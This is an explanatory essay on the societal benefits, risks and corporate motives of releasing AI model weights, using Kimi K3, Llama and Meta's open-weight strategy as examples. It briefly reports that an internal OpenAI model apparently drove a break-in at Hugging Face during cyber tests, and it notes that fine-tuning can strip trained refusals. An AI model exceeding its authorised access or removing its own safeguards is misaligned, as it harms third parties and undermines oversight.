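# Releasing AI model weights: societal benefits, societal risks and corporate benefits

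## What it means to release a model's weights

A modern AI model consists mostly of billions of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the model gives good answers. The finished weights determine what the model can do and how it behaves. To release the weights, a company posts them online, often on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anyone can then download them, run the model on their own machines and alter it, and the company cannot take the copies back. A model released this way is called an open-weight model.

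Developers, researchers and governments disagree about whether companies should release model weights. Supporters expect cheaper technology and more independent research, while critics fear misuse that nobody can monitor or stop. Companies also have commercial reasons to release weights or keep them private. These arguments all depend on what a company releases and to whom.

### Fine-tuning, safeguards and licences

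To use a model, a computer loads the weights into memory and uses them to compute a reply to the user's text. With hosted access, this happens on the provider's servers, and the user sees only what comes back through an app or a programming interface (API). Someone who holds the weights can run the model without the provider and can also fine-tune it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by over 100 experts, defines fine-tuning as adapting a model after its initial training by training it on additional data. Because fine-tuning adjusts weights that are already trained, it needs much less data and computing than the original training (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, *Beyond Release*, 2025).

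Developers train some safeguards into a model's weights, using examples that teach it to refuse requests such as one for a weapon recipe. Other safeguards run on the provider's servers, such as filters that check requests and replies, and monitoring that lets the provider find and close abusive accounts. Someone who downloads the weights gets only the trained refusals, and fine-tuning can remove these, sometimes by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, cites research in which training on harmless, widely used data weakened a model's refusals. Removable safeguards still have some use. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), an economic model of release decisions, assumes that skilled attackers remove them but that they can deter casual misusers.

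A licence sets the legal terms for using a model's weights. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, lets anyone use, copy, modify and sell its Kimi K3 model free of charge, with conditions for larger firms. A company that sells access to AI models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if its corporate group takes in more than $20 million over any twelve months. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". Purely internal use is exempt from both conditions. The technology blog Interconnected calls the revenue threshold for resellers comically low, since almost every cloud platform that resells models is above it.

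Terms like these do little to stop a fraudster, though they bind a cloud company with a legal department. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that restrictions on use are hard to enforce and easy for malicious actors to ignore. The terms' legal basis is also uncertain, because courts have not settled whether copyright covers weights, according to *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, a survey by the software-industry analyst firm RedMonk.

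### From internal use to open-source AI

A developer can stop at several points between keeping a model to itself and publishing everything about it.

Internal use is the most closed option. For example, only OpenAI's staff and systems use its research model IM1. A model kept in-house can still cause harm. Commey recounts that OpenAI's investigators named IM1 as the principal driver of a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face that grew out of OpenAI's internal cyber tests.

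Anthropic offers Claude Opus 5 through hosted access, so customers can send it requests but never hold the weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, which means others can download its weights. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, the blogger Simon Willison (2026) credits Moonshot for consistently describing K3 as "open weight" and not trying to call its licence "open source". Open-source AI also requires that others have enough information about the training data, enough code and enough legal permission to study, change and share the model freely. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, releases the training data and code for its OLMo family of models as well as the weights.

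Some research needs that extra material. Kapoor and colleagues explain that researchers have to compare a model with its training data to find out how it picks up a bias. Researchers also need the training data to check test scores, since a model may do well on an exam because it was trained on the questions.

Tse and colleagues observe that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot undo the release of an open one. Companies can still change course with their next model, as Moonshot did. Its first Kimi model was closed, and Interconnected reports that the company switched to open weights because that model attracted so little interest.

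### Five properties of open models

The paper by Kapoor and colleagues lists five properties that separate open models from closed ones, and attributes both the benefits and the risks of open models to these properties. Some of its 25 authors are at companies that publish or host open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face.

Open models give broader access. Restrictions on who may download them tend to fail. For example, Meta intended the weights of its first LLaMA model for approved researchers, but they leaked in March 2023. The leak let scientists whom Meta had never approved study a capable model, and it also let anyone use the model to write spam.

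Open models are also easier to customise. A small team can fine-tune one for a language that large developers neglect, and someone else can use the same technique to remove its refusals. The difference from hosted models is partly one of degree, because some providers let customers fine-tune those too, and Kapoor and colleagues cite work showing that this leads to similar problems.

People can run and adapt an open model on their own computers. A hospital, for example, can use one to process patient records without sending them to an outside company. Local use also benefits propagandists. A provider can build a hidden mark into everything its hosted model writes so that others can recognise the text as machine-made, but Tse and colleagues note that someone who runs the model locally can leave the mark out.

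Once people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can revoke their access. The developer can ask websites to stop offering the file, but existing copies remain and users can pass them on. This often helps science. Companies regularly retire closed models, and then no one can repeat experiments that used them, whereas a downloaded copy stays as it was. Defects also remain in downloaded copies. The provider of a hosted model can fix a dangerous flaw for every customer at once, while a fix for an open model reaches only the people who install it.

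Finally, the developer cannot monitor or moderate use. Kapoor and colleagues mention a 2022 study by Park and colleagues that simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech, and needed a model without safety filters because most closed models would have suppressed the output. People who want to generate real abuse also need a model without those filters. Some oversight is still possible when people use an open model through a specialised hosting company, which knows what model it is running and can cooperate with the developer. There is no such intermediary when people run the model on their own computers.

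The same property of released weights can produce both a benefit and a harm, so it is often hard to remove only the harm. For example, developers would catch more abuse if they could see every use of a model, but a hospital using the model would lose its privacy.

### How release practice has varied

Developers normally published model weights before the practice became controversial. OpenAI released GPT-1 with its weights in June 2018. In 2019 it held back the full GPT-2, citing dangers including spam and offensive output. The dates below come from Commey, except GPT-3's, which comes from RedMonk.

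| Model | Developer | Announced | Release of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | In stages; the largest version after 264 days, in November 2019 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | None; hosted access only |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta | July 2024 | Same day |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | Same day |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | August 2025 | Same day |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026, eleven days after hosted access began |

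For Llama 3.1, RedMonk gives a delay of 96 days instead of none, probably because it counts from an earlier date. Meta launched Llama 3 on 18 April 2024 and said that a much larger version was still in training. It launched that version 96 days later as part of Llama 3.1.

RedMonk claims that Chinese developers now typically publish weights within 10 to 14 days, while American developers frequently take a hundred days or more, if they publish at all. This comparison depends on the starting date, since counting from a preview makes a company look slower than counting from the launch, and gpt-oss does not fit the pattern. RedMonk also thinks that delays used to come mostly from safety reviews but now have mostly commercial motives. That is plausible for Kimi K3. At the start of the eleven-day wait for its weights, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*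 (2026) pointed out that outside developers could not inspect, modify or run the model themselves. Anyone who wanted to use it during that time had to go through Moonshot. But Moonshot gave a different reason for the wait, saying that it was preparing the rollout with hosting partners and software maintainers.

By late summer 2026, AI developers were not moving in a common direction on releasing weights. Of the 96 models that RedMonk tracks, 51% were open in some way. Meta, long the best-known American publisher of weights, kept its Muse Spark model closed in the spring. In August it announced a smaller related model, Muse Glimmer, whose weights it planned to release later. Meta had made Glimmer by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Alibaba released a 27-billion-weight version of Qwen 3.8-Max under a standard open-source licence and a 2.4-trillion-weight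 version under a restrictive one. By then, the largest and best open models were nearly all Chinese, though they still trailed the best closed models.

### Kimi K3: downloadable, but hard to run

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, or parameters, stored in a 1.56-terabyte file. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of it is divided into sub-networks called "experts", and only a few of them run at a time. Each expert layer has 896 experts and uses 16 of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). According to the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), about 104 billion parameters are active at a time. This saves computation but not much memory, because different tokens use different experts and the machine has to keep all of them loaded.

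The announcement, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends running the model on a linked group of 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models in data centres. That number is for efficiency, and the model can run on fewer. On the day the weights came out, the chip maker AMD (2026) described running K3 on a single server with eight of its MI355X chips. The weights alone took up about 191 of the 288 gibibytes of memory on each chip. AMD's engineers left out the part of the model that handles images and limited each text to about 16,000 tokens, although K3 can in principle take a million. They checked the result on 1,319 school-level mathematics problems but made no claim about speed.

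Eight such chips still cost far more than a household or a small clinic could afford. Solaiman and colleagues put the price of an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, at roughly $25,000 in early 2025. Holding K3's weights would take 20 of them, at a cost of about $500,000, and the 64 that Moonshot recommends would cost $1.6 million before servers, electricity and staff. Users often reduce the memory a model needs by storing each weight with fewer digits, but Moonshot already releases most of K3 in a compact four-bit format, which leaves less room for further reduction.

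Solaiman and colleagues distinguish release, which makes a component available, from access, which also takes hardware, skill and money. Openness alone is a poor guide to access. The smaller gpt-oss model runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, as much as many laptops have, and some small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 run on a personal computer.

Most people who use K3 will therefore use it on someone else's machines, but the release gave them more providers to choose from. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that within three days of the launch, Moonshot had stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Published weights allow other companies to meet the excess demand, and Willison counted seven providers offering K3 on the day the weights appeared.

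Competition among hosts can also hold prices down. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) argues that because R1's weights were public, the cost of renting accelerators limited the price and no single vendor could set it. This effect was not yet visible on K3's first day, when most of the seven providers charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The clause that requires larger hosts to make a deal with Moonshot may be part of the reason, though first-day prices are weak evidence. Customers of these hosts have more companies to choose from, but they are still using hosted access, so their data goes to the host, which can monitor what they do.

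### Who is affected

The developer gives up control over its model and some of the revenue from hosting it, but reaches users it could not have served. Rivals have to compete with a model that customers can download for free, but they can also build on it. Chip makers and cloud companies sell what people need to run the model, which is why AMD had its instructions ready on the first day. Users who can afford the hardware get more choice over where their data goes and which version they rely on. Researchers can examine the model directly. Governments find a file already copied abroad much harder to regulate than a company's service, and in the case of K3, some American officials were soon talking of a ban.

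Another group affected is the victims of misuse, such as someone who loses savings to a scam or finds fake sexual images of herself online. They may never have dealt with the developer or heard of the model. Commey sets out what evidence laboratories, cloud providers, business customers, security maintainers and regulators should each gather before a decision to release or adopt a model. Victims are not included because they don't make these decisions.

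## How to tell societal benefits, societal risks and corporate benefits apart

Published lists of the effects of releasing weights often don't show who gains and who loses. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) puts 15 potential benefits of openness in a single list. *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, by the US government agency NTIA, groups effects under subjects such as public safety and competition.

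To help sort arguments about releasing weights, we can ask who gains or loses, and whether the effect would still count if the releasing company earned nothing from it.

A societal benefit is a gain to people other than the releasing company. For example, speakers of a neglected language gain when someone fine-tunes an open-weight model for it, even if the company earns nothing from it. A societal risk is a possible harm to people other than the releasing company, such as a scam that someone writes with the model. The victim's loss counts regardless of what the company earns.

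A corporate benefit is a gain to the releasing company or to firms that sell products people use with the model. Economists call such products complements, because they sell better when the model becomes cheaper. AMD, for instance, can sell more chips if more people run Kimi K3 themselves. This gain is a corporate benefit because it depends on AMD earning money from the extra sales.

The question about earnings is most useful when an effect reaches both the company and others. Suppose Meta and a thousand other teams adopt a faster way to run Meta's Llama models. Even if Meta earned nothing from it, the other teams would still have faster software, so their gain is a societal benefit. Meta's savings are a corporate benefit.

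Government economists often use "social benefit" more broadly. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising public spending, applies the term to value for any stakeholder, including businesses. By that definition, Meta's profit from a release is a social benefit. This makes sense for a final total, since shareholders and employees are also members of society. But people who hear that a release is "good for society" usually assume it benefits someone other than the company, so it helps to list the company's gains separately before adding everything up.

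Most societal benefits and risks are externalities, which are gains or harms to others that don't enter the decision-maker's own accounts. The usual example is a factory that pollutes a river without paying for the damage. Similarly, a scientist can learn from downloaded weights without paying the developer, and the developer doesn't compensate people who are scammed using the model. A company that considers only its own accounts could therefore withhold a model that would do a lot of good or release one that would do a lot of harm.

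### New value and transfers

Some gains from a release are matched by someone else's loss. HM Treasury defines an economic transfer as a payment for which the payer gets no good or service in return. The payer loses exactly what the recipient gains, so the transfer does not in itself make society better or worse off. According to the research organisation Equitable Growth (2023), when a regulation makes employers pay their staff more, US agencies report the extra pay as a transfer and not as a benefit.

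A price cut that helps users and hurts a rival is partly a transfer. Suppose a design studio pays an AI provider $100 a month for hosted access that costs the provider $40 to supply. Another company then releases the weights of a comparable model, and competition forces the provider to cut its price to $50. The studio is now $50 a month better off and the provider $50 worse off. This isn't a transfer in HM Treasury's strict sense, because the studio gets a service for its money, but the gain and loss cancel out as they would in a transfer. Economists call effects that operate only through prices "pecuniary externalities".

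The lower price can also create new value. For example, a school that values access at $70 a month would not buy it at $100 but would at $50. The school then gains $20 a month, the provider earns $10 more than it spends on the service, and their combined gain of $30 is not a loss to anyone else. A release also creates new value if it reduces the real cost of providing the service, for instance because outside engineers find a way to run the model on fewer chips.

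HM Treasury allows analysts either to count a transfer on both sides or to leave it out. They shouldn't count the studio's saving as a societal benefit and ignore the provider's loss. Both permitted methods give the same net result, but they give different ratios of benefits to costs. If the release creates $30 of new value and causes $10 of harm elsewhere, leaving out the transfer gives a net gain of $20 and a ratio of 3 to 1. Counting the $50 transfer on both sides raises benefits to $80 and costs to $60, so the net gain is still $20 but the ratio falls to about 1.3 to 1. HM Treasury therefore warns that including transfers can push the ratio artificially towards one.

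Transfers still matter to the people involved. In a comment on US guidelines, Equitable Growth objected that analysts can hide real hardship by reporting transfers separately. It cited the official analysis of a 2019 proposal to restrict American food assistance. The analysis listed billions of dollars in cuts only as a transfer from beneficiaries to the government, although losing food aid can cause a family further harm. HM Treasury addresses this by requiring a separate analysis of which groups end up better or worse off. Someone could reasonably support open weights as fairer because they move money from large AI companies to small businesses, but that doesn't show that the release made society richer overall.

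### What a release costs the company

Releasing weights can also reduce a company's sales, expose it to legal liability, damage its reputation and help its rivals. A list of societal benefits, societal risks and corporate benefits doesn't include these harms to the company.

Lost sales are the most obvious cost to the developer, because customers who can download a model or use another host may not pay the developer. In *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, Nolan (2026) writes that the Llama models gave Meta influence over the wider AI industry, while rivals earned more revenue by selling access to closed models. This comparison doesn't show how much revenue Meta gave up, since a closed Llama might have attracted few paying customers. Moonshot's licence terms for large hosts of Kimi K3 are one way to limit such losses.

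Licences can also limit how much a release helps the developer's rivals. When Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, any organisation with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for a separate licence (Fortune, 2023). The terms also prohibited using the model to improve other large language models. Alibaba put a similar prohibition in the licence for Qwen1.5, according to *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025).

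In Meta's *Q2 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), two years after Llama 2, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg still worries about rivals. He says that some models are becoming too big to be practical for many other people, so Meta had to consider whether sharing them would be useful or "primarily helping competitors". In the same answer he mentions safety concerns about far more advanced AI. Both are reasons to withhold weights, but only danger to the public is a societal risk, since helping competitors harms Meta's business.

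A societal risk can also harm the developer. After the weights of the first LLaMA model leaked in 2023, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta to demand answers. GZERO Media quotes their charge that Meta had apparently "put a powerful tool in the hands of bad actors". The abuse they feared is a societal risk, while the political trouble for Meta is a harm to the company. Liability can shift part of a societal harm to the developer. If a victim loses $100,000 and a court orders the developer to pay $60,000 of it, the victim bears the other $40,000. The total harm is still $100,000, so adding the damages to it would count $60,000 twice.

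Money a company has already spent on training a model is not a cost of release, because the company has spent it whether or not it publishes the weights. HM Treasury tells analysts to leave out sunk costs, which nobody can now change. But if publishing the weights would leave less money for the next model, that future loss does count.

An analysis that leaves out corporate costs makes it seem that companies can only gain from releasing weights. Concern for safety then looks like the only likely reason so many withhold them. Corporate costs also affect the public, because a company that keeps losing money by releasing weights will probably stop.

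### Sorting the claims of Zuckerberg's 2024 letter

On 23 July 2024, the day Meta released Llama 3.1, Zuckerberg published a letter called "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". It is a good example for sorting arguments because he explained under separate headings why open models were good for developers, for Meta and for the world. The letter describes Meta's position at that time. The company later mixed open and closed releases, and Nolan reports that in August 2026 it announced plans to open the weights of its most advanced model.

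| Zuckerberg's claim | Heading in the letter | Kind of argument |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations can fine-tune models for their own needs and keep sensitive data to themselves | Developers | Societal benefit |
| Running Llama 3.1 costs developers about half as much as using closed models such as GPT-4o | Developers | Societal benefit, possibly in part a transfer |
| Meta avoids dependence on a competitor's closed technology | Meta | Corporate benefit |
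| Outsiders will build tools and improvements around Llama | Meta | Corporate benefit for Meta, societal benefit for other users |
| Meta gives away little advantage and does not live from selling access to models | Meta | Corporate cost, which Zuckerberg considers small |
| More people get access to AI, and power is less concentrated | World | Societal benefit |
| Open models are safer because many people can examine them | World | Societal risk, which Zuckerberg considers smaller than for closed models |
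| Closing models would put the United States and its allies at a disadvantage | World | Societal benefit of release for some countries |

The letter's headings don't exactly match the kinds of argument. Developers outside Meta are part of the rest of society, even if they work for profit, so their gains are societal benefits. Under the heading about Meta, Zuckerberg also answered people who asked whether he was giving up a technical advantage. He expected competitors to have models of similar quality anyway, and he pointed out that Meta did not make money by selling access to models. Both claims are about how much Meta would lose by releasing a model, and whether the first is true depends on which model it is. A year later, on the earnings call, he was less sure that releasing Meta's largest models would be worthwhile.

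The claim about running costs compares the cost of running Llama on a developer's own machines with the price of using a closed model, which may have included a profit margin. Any savings from avoiding that margin were the closed provider's loss, while any savings from Llama needing less computing for the same work were new value.

Zuckerberg's complaint about Apple involves both a corporate benefit and a possible societal benefit of open AI. Shibu (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing*, reports that building Meta's services on Apple's closed platform was a major reason for Zuckerberg's support of open AI. Freedom from another company's rules is a corporate benefit for Meta. But Zuckerberg also wrote that Meta and many other companies could build better services without such rules, which would benefit their users even if Meta earned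 nothing extra.

### Hard cases

**Outside improvements that return to the developer.** In the letter, Zuckerberg said that Meta had saved billions of dollars by publishing its designs for servers and data centres, because suppliers then standardised on them. Those savings were a corporate benefit. Other companies could buy the standard equipment too, and what they saved was a societal benefit. Similarly, when a volunteer speeds up an open-weight model and shares the code, the developer and other users can both benefit, because anyone can copy the code without taking it away from someone else.

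However, the volunteer gives up time. Foster describes the criticism that companies use open-source software to turn free labour and shared intellectual property into private profit. This objection is strongest when only the company can make much use of the work, and weaker when contributors improve a model for their own purposes and everyone else can use the result.

**Safety research on a company's own model.** ConductAtlas, a website that tracks company policies, quotes a passage from Meta's safety framework which says that independent assessments improve Meta's models and contribute to better risk evaluation in the field. An improved Meta model is a corporate benefit, though its users may gain too. Better methods for finding flaws in any company's models are a societal benefit.

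Research that finds a flaw in the released model itself is harder to classify. Suppose a university team discovers that a model gives dangerous medical advice after certain kinds of fine-tuning, and the developer corrects this in the next version. If people faced this danger only because the company had released the weights, the discovery reduces a societal risk of the release. An analyst can subtract the prevented harm from the expected harm, but shouldn't also count it as a societal benefit.

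**Some gains for one country are losses for another.** In comments to NTIA, Meta (2024) argued that if developers around the world built on American technology, the United States would gain decades of technological leadership. Chinese officials could make the same argument for Kimi K3. Leadership is a ranking, so a country can move into first place only by displacing another. By contrast, if a Brazilian hospital uses an American or Chinese model to process its records, its patients can benefit without making patients elsewhere worse off.

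Whether a national advantage counts as a societal benefit depends on which society is meant. An argument about American leadership, for example, isn't necessarily about the whole world, even if its heading says it is. HM Treasury's guide concerns value to the population that the UK government serves. Viscusi (2024), an economist at Vanderbilt University, recommended that US agencies report domestic benefits whenever they report global ones. With both figures, a reader can see whether a proposal helps the world, mainly helps one country, or helps one country at the expense of others.

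**A startup that depends on free models.** A startup that builds software for lawyers on top of Llama is a company, but it didn't release Llama. Its customers may get cheaper or better software, and this would count even if Meta earned nothing. The gain is therefore a societal benefit, except for any part that the startup takes from competing firms. If a startup instead rents out computers on which people run Llama, its profit is a corporate benefit because, like AMD, it sells something that people use with the model. One firm can do both, so it is better to classify each source of its income than the firm as a whole.

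Dependence on free models is also a risk for the startup. Foster observes that developers of open models rarely publish their full training data. Without that data, and with computing so expensive, firms that build on these models may not be able to recreate them or keep up with the latest technology. They can keep their copy, but they can't make the developer release another. The possible harm to the startup and its customers is a societal risk, and the influence the developer gains over them is a corporate benefit. The size of the risk depends on what the startup would have used otherwise. With hosted access, it would have depended on a provider that could raise the price or withdraw the model, so the release may have made it less dependent.

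### Sorting arguments instead of facts

Whether a fact counts as a societal benefit, a societal risk or a corporate benefit depends on the argument it is used in. For example, many developers build on Llama. Someone could argue that this gives the public more and cheaper products, which is a societal benefit, or that it makes Meta's technology an industry standard, which is a corporate benefit. A critic could reply that a hidden flaw in Llama would affect thousands of products, which is a societal risk. A Meta shareholder might object that some of these developers work for Meta's competitors, which is a disadvantage for the company.

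All four arguments could be sound, but each needs different evidence. The claim about cheaper products requires a comparison with what people would have paid if Meta had not released Llama. The claim that Meta gains from setting a standard requires evidence of savings or sales that resulted from it. The critic would need to know how many products share the same weights and how quickly their makers install fixes, and the shareholder would need to know what the competitors would have used instead of Llama.

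## The societal benefits: research, access, competition and dispersed power

Supporters of open weights give four main reasons why a release helps people outside the company. The table sets out each reason as premises and a conclusion.

| Subject | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Outsiders discover things about models that developers miss or keep quiet. Some of this work requires the weights. | Release adds to public knowledge about AI, including its flaws. |
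| Access | Some people can't afford hosted models, can't send their data away, have no reliable connection or speak a neglected language. Published weights let someone serve them. | Release lets more people benefit from AI. |
| Competition | Few firms can pay to train a capable model. With published weights, a firm can start from a finished one. | Release brings in more competitors, which lowers prices and improves products. |
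| Dispersed power | Whoever controls the only copies of a model decides who may use it. Nobody can take back published weights. | Release stops a few firms or governments from deciding who may use AI. |

People also use open-weight models for many useful tasks they could have done another way. The marginal benefit of a release is what it adds beyond hosted access and existing models. Suppose a clinic saves 100 hours of paperwork a month with a new open-weight model. If last year's open model would have saved 90 hours and a hosted model 80, the marginal benefit to the clinic is 10 hours. It would be the full 100 if privacy rules barred hosted models and no older open model could do the work.

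### Research and independent checks

Outside researchers need a model's weights for some kinds of research but not others. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) compares the access that different kinds require. Hosted access is often enough for a team that wants to measure how often a model gives bad medical advice, since the team can send it thousands of questions and score the replies. Researchers who want to change a model's behaviour usually have to fine-tune it. Some providers offer fine-tuning on their own servers, but they may limit the training data or the amount of training. Interpretability researchers, who study how a model arrives at its answers, need the weights or nearly equivalent access because they have to read and alter the numbers inside the model.

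Open weights also make it easier to find a model's flaws. Tse and colleagues point out that red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, can test an open model with the same public tools that real attackers would use. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) cites research on open models that produced safer fine-tuning methods and showed how easily safeguards break.

Answering some research questions requires information that the weights don't contain. Seger and colleagues describe a study of instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions. The researchers left out a comparison between OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT because they couldn't tell whether instruction tuning was the only difference between the two. OpenAI could have solved this problem by explaining how it trained the models, without releasing the weights of either.

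Scientists use open models widely. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million research articles for the names of language models. It used software to separate papers that used a model in their research from those that only mentioned one, which left about 157,000 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. Among papers that used a single family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT or Alibaba's Qwen, the share using an open-weight family reached 44% in the first half of 2026. GPT's share was also 44% in that period, down from 81% in 2023. Among papers that used several families, 87% included an open one.

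These figures measure how often scientists use open models, not how often they need the weights. A scientist can query a hosted copy of Qwen just as she would GPT. Dunivin warns against reading the increase as a commitment to open science, because Chinese models drove the recent growth while use of Meta's Llama and the French Mistral models declined. But a researcher who needs weights would also switch from Llama to a better open model, so the decline doesn't show that researchers can do without them.

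Lack of computing power is a more serious problem for the research argument. Seger and colleagues note that researchers outside the large companies sometimes can't run the most capable models even when they have the weights. Smaller models aren't always a substitute, since they may lack the abilities that researchers want to study. Seger and colleagues also judged in 2023 that interpretability methods were too immature for the largest models, so releasing those models would not yet help the field much. That judgement is now three years old, but the largest open models have since become harder to run. A university may be able to rent the hardware for a short experiment, but probably not for years of work.

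Releasing weights therefore adds the most to studies of a model's inner workings and to experiments that others must be able to repeat on the same copy. It often adds little to ordinary tests of what a model says.

### Cheaper, private and local use

Open models are usually cheaper to use, even when another company hosts them. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied prices and usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to models from many companies. In the summer of 2025, the average price, weighted by usage, was $1.86 per million input tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, or 87% less.

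Part of such a price gap could reflect quality, since open models scored about 10% lower than closed ones on a test of graduate-level science. But *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open models still cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores. Three of the paper's four authors worked for Microsoft or Amazon, which sell access to both kinds of model.

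By 2026, some of the best open models were no longer so cheap. The investor Tunguz (2026) compared prices in July, assuming nine input tokens for every output token. The median leading open model cost only about 15% less than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, while the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost about 90% less. Because the comparison uses only one closed model, it doesn't give the average difference across the market.

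Usage of open models grew quickly during the same period. The cloud company Vercel runs a gateway that, like OpenRouter, passes requests from customers' software to many models. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that open models' share of the gateway's tokens rose from 11% in April 2026 to 36% in July. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports a single-day record of 62% in August. Tunguz found an even higher share on OpenRouter in June.

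| Period | Platform | Open share of tokens | Open share of spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May to September 2025 | OpenRouter | 21% | 4% | Nagle and Yue |
| April 2026 | Vercel | 11% | Under 4% | Vercel |
| June 2026 | OpenRouter | 69% | Not given | Tunguz |
| July 2026 | Vercel | 36% | 9% | Vercel |
| 22 August 2026 | Vercel | 62% | Not given | Constellation Research |

Neither platform represents the whole market. Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handled around 1% of it in 2025, and its users had chosen a service that makes switching between models easy. Vercel's own figures for open models cover only four developers, all Chinese, so they leave out models such as Llama and gpt-oss. Neither platform can count what people run on their own machines.

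A different measure suggests that most businesses had changed little. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) cites data from Ramp, which tracks its business customers' spending on AI. In July 2026, 6.1% of the businesses that bought AI paid for platforms offering open and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January. Ramp's figure counts businesses instead of tokens, so a few heavy users could shift a large share of a gateway's traffic while hardly affecting it.

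#### How much money do open models save?

Nagle and Yue estimate that customers could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by choosing open models more often. For each week from June to August, they checked whether each closed model in use on OpenRouter had an open alternative with both a higher test score and a lower price. If so, they calculated what the same number of tokens would have cost with the open model. Switching would have cut total spending by between 57% and 80%, depending on the test and on how they picked the replacement. They then applied the median reduction of 70.6% to the market for language model APIs, which they estimated at $35.1 billion.

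Nobody received this $24.8 billion, because customers kept paying for closed models. They may have done so because switching takes work, because they valued qualities that tests don't measure, or because they hadn't heard of the alternatives. Nagle and Yue can't tell how much each reason matters. The estimate also doesn't subtract what a business would lose by switching from a more reliable model that it pays extra for. Much of the saving would have been a transfer from closed providers to their customers.

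Another of their calculations comes closer to measuring marginal benefit. It estimates how much more users of open models would have paid if those models hadn't existed and the users had switched to the cheapest closed model that performed at least as well. The total across the whole market is between $350 million and $1.23 billion. This amount is so much smaller partly because open models had few users in 2025. Closed developers also sold cheap models, some of which cost less than open models of similar quality.

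Even this smaller figure includes some transfers, but in other ways it probably understates the benefit. It takes the prices of closed models as given, although Nagle and Yue think cheap open alternatives help hold those prices down. It also leaves out fine-tuned models and local use, and open models have gained many users since. Nagle has a position at the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, but the paper openly reports how much smaller the realised savings were.

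#### Privacy, offline use and neglected languages

Some people run models themselves for reasons that have little to do with price. Lee and colleagues analysed 134 discussions, posted between March 2023 and January 2025, from r/LocalLLaMA, an online forum about running models on one's own hardware. Members wanted to keep their data private, avoid refusals, experiment, and rely on a model that a company couldn't suddenly change. They also complained that the software was hard to learn. Because these members are enthusiasts, the study can't show how many other people would want to run models locally.

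Tse and colleagues expect open weights to help speakers of neglected languages but don't measure the improvement. Z.AI, which co-wrote their guide, publishes open models. Seger and colleagues mention groups such as EleutherAI and BigScience that had projects for speakers of less dominant languages. However, members of r/LocalLLaMA considered closed models better with multiple languages. Someone who speaks a neglected language may therefore be better off with a large hosted model until somebody fine-tunes an open one.

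Cheap hosted models weaken the access argument more generally. OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano, for example, cost about a sixth of the average price per token on Vercel's gateway in July 2026. An open model may add little for a student who has an internet connection and no confidential data to send. It adds much more for a hospital that must keep records on its premises, or a school with an unreliable connection.

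### Competition and lower barriers for startups

Open models attract more competing hosts than closed ones. Nagle and Yue counted 16 companies offering DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. Several sellers don't guarantee competition if the developer controls the price. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was available from five sources on OpenRouter, and all charged the same price.

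Open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, though the correlation was weak, at -0.23. The extra hosts may not have caused the lower prices, since a small model that is cheap to run may attract more hosts. MIT Sloan reports that Nagle compared these hosts to Red Hat, a company that sells support for the free operating system Linux. Customers get the advantages of free software while a vendor handles reliability and security.

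Demirer and colleagues found signs that more companies were entering the market. Between early and late 2025, the number of companies hosting models rose from 27 to 90, and the number of organisations making them rose from 43 to 85. Most of the new makers specialised in open models, while the number of closed developers hardly changed. The paper used data from OpenRouter, which was growing fast, so some of these companies may have already existed and only joined the platform that year. Some makers also modify other developers' models instead of training their own, which is what we would expect if the competition argument is right.

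Seger and colleagues argue that open models are most useful for adapting AI to new tasks and products, because many people can experiment with them. They expect open models to help less with building the most capable systems, since that also takes expensive computing, data and staff.

A free model can discourage new developers. A startup that spends $50 million on training has to recover the money from customers who could download a similar model for nothing. Release may therefore increase competition among companies that host models or build products with them, while reducing the number that try to train their own. The number of model developers grew during 2025, which suggests that discouragement wasn't yet the main effect, but that growth doesn't show how many of them could cover their costs.

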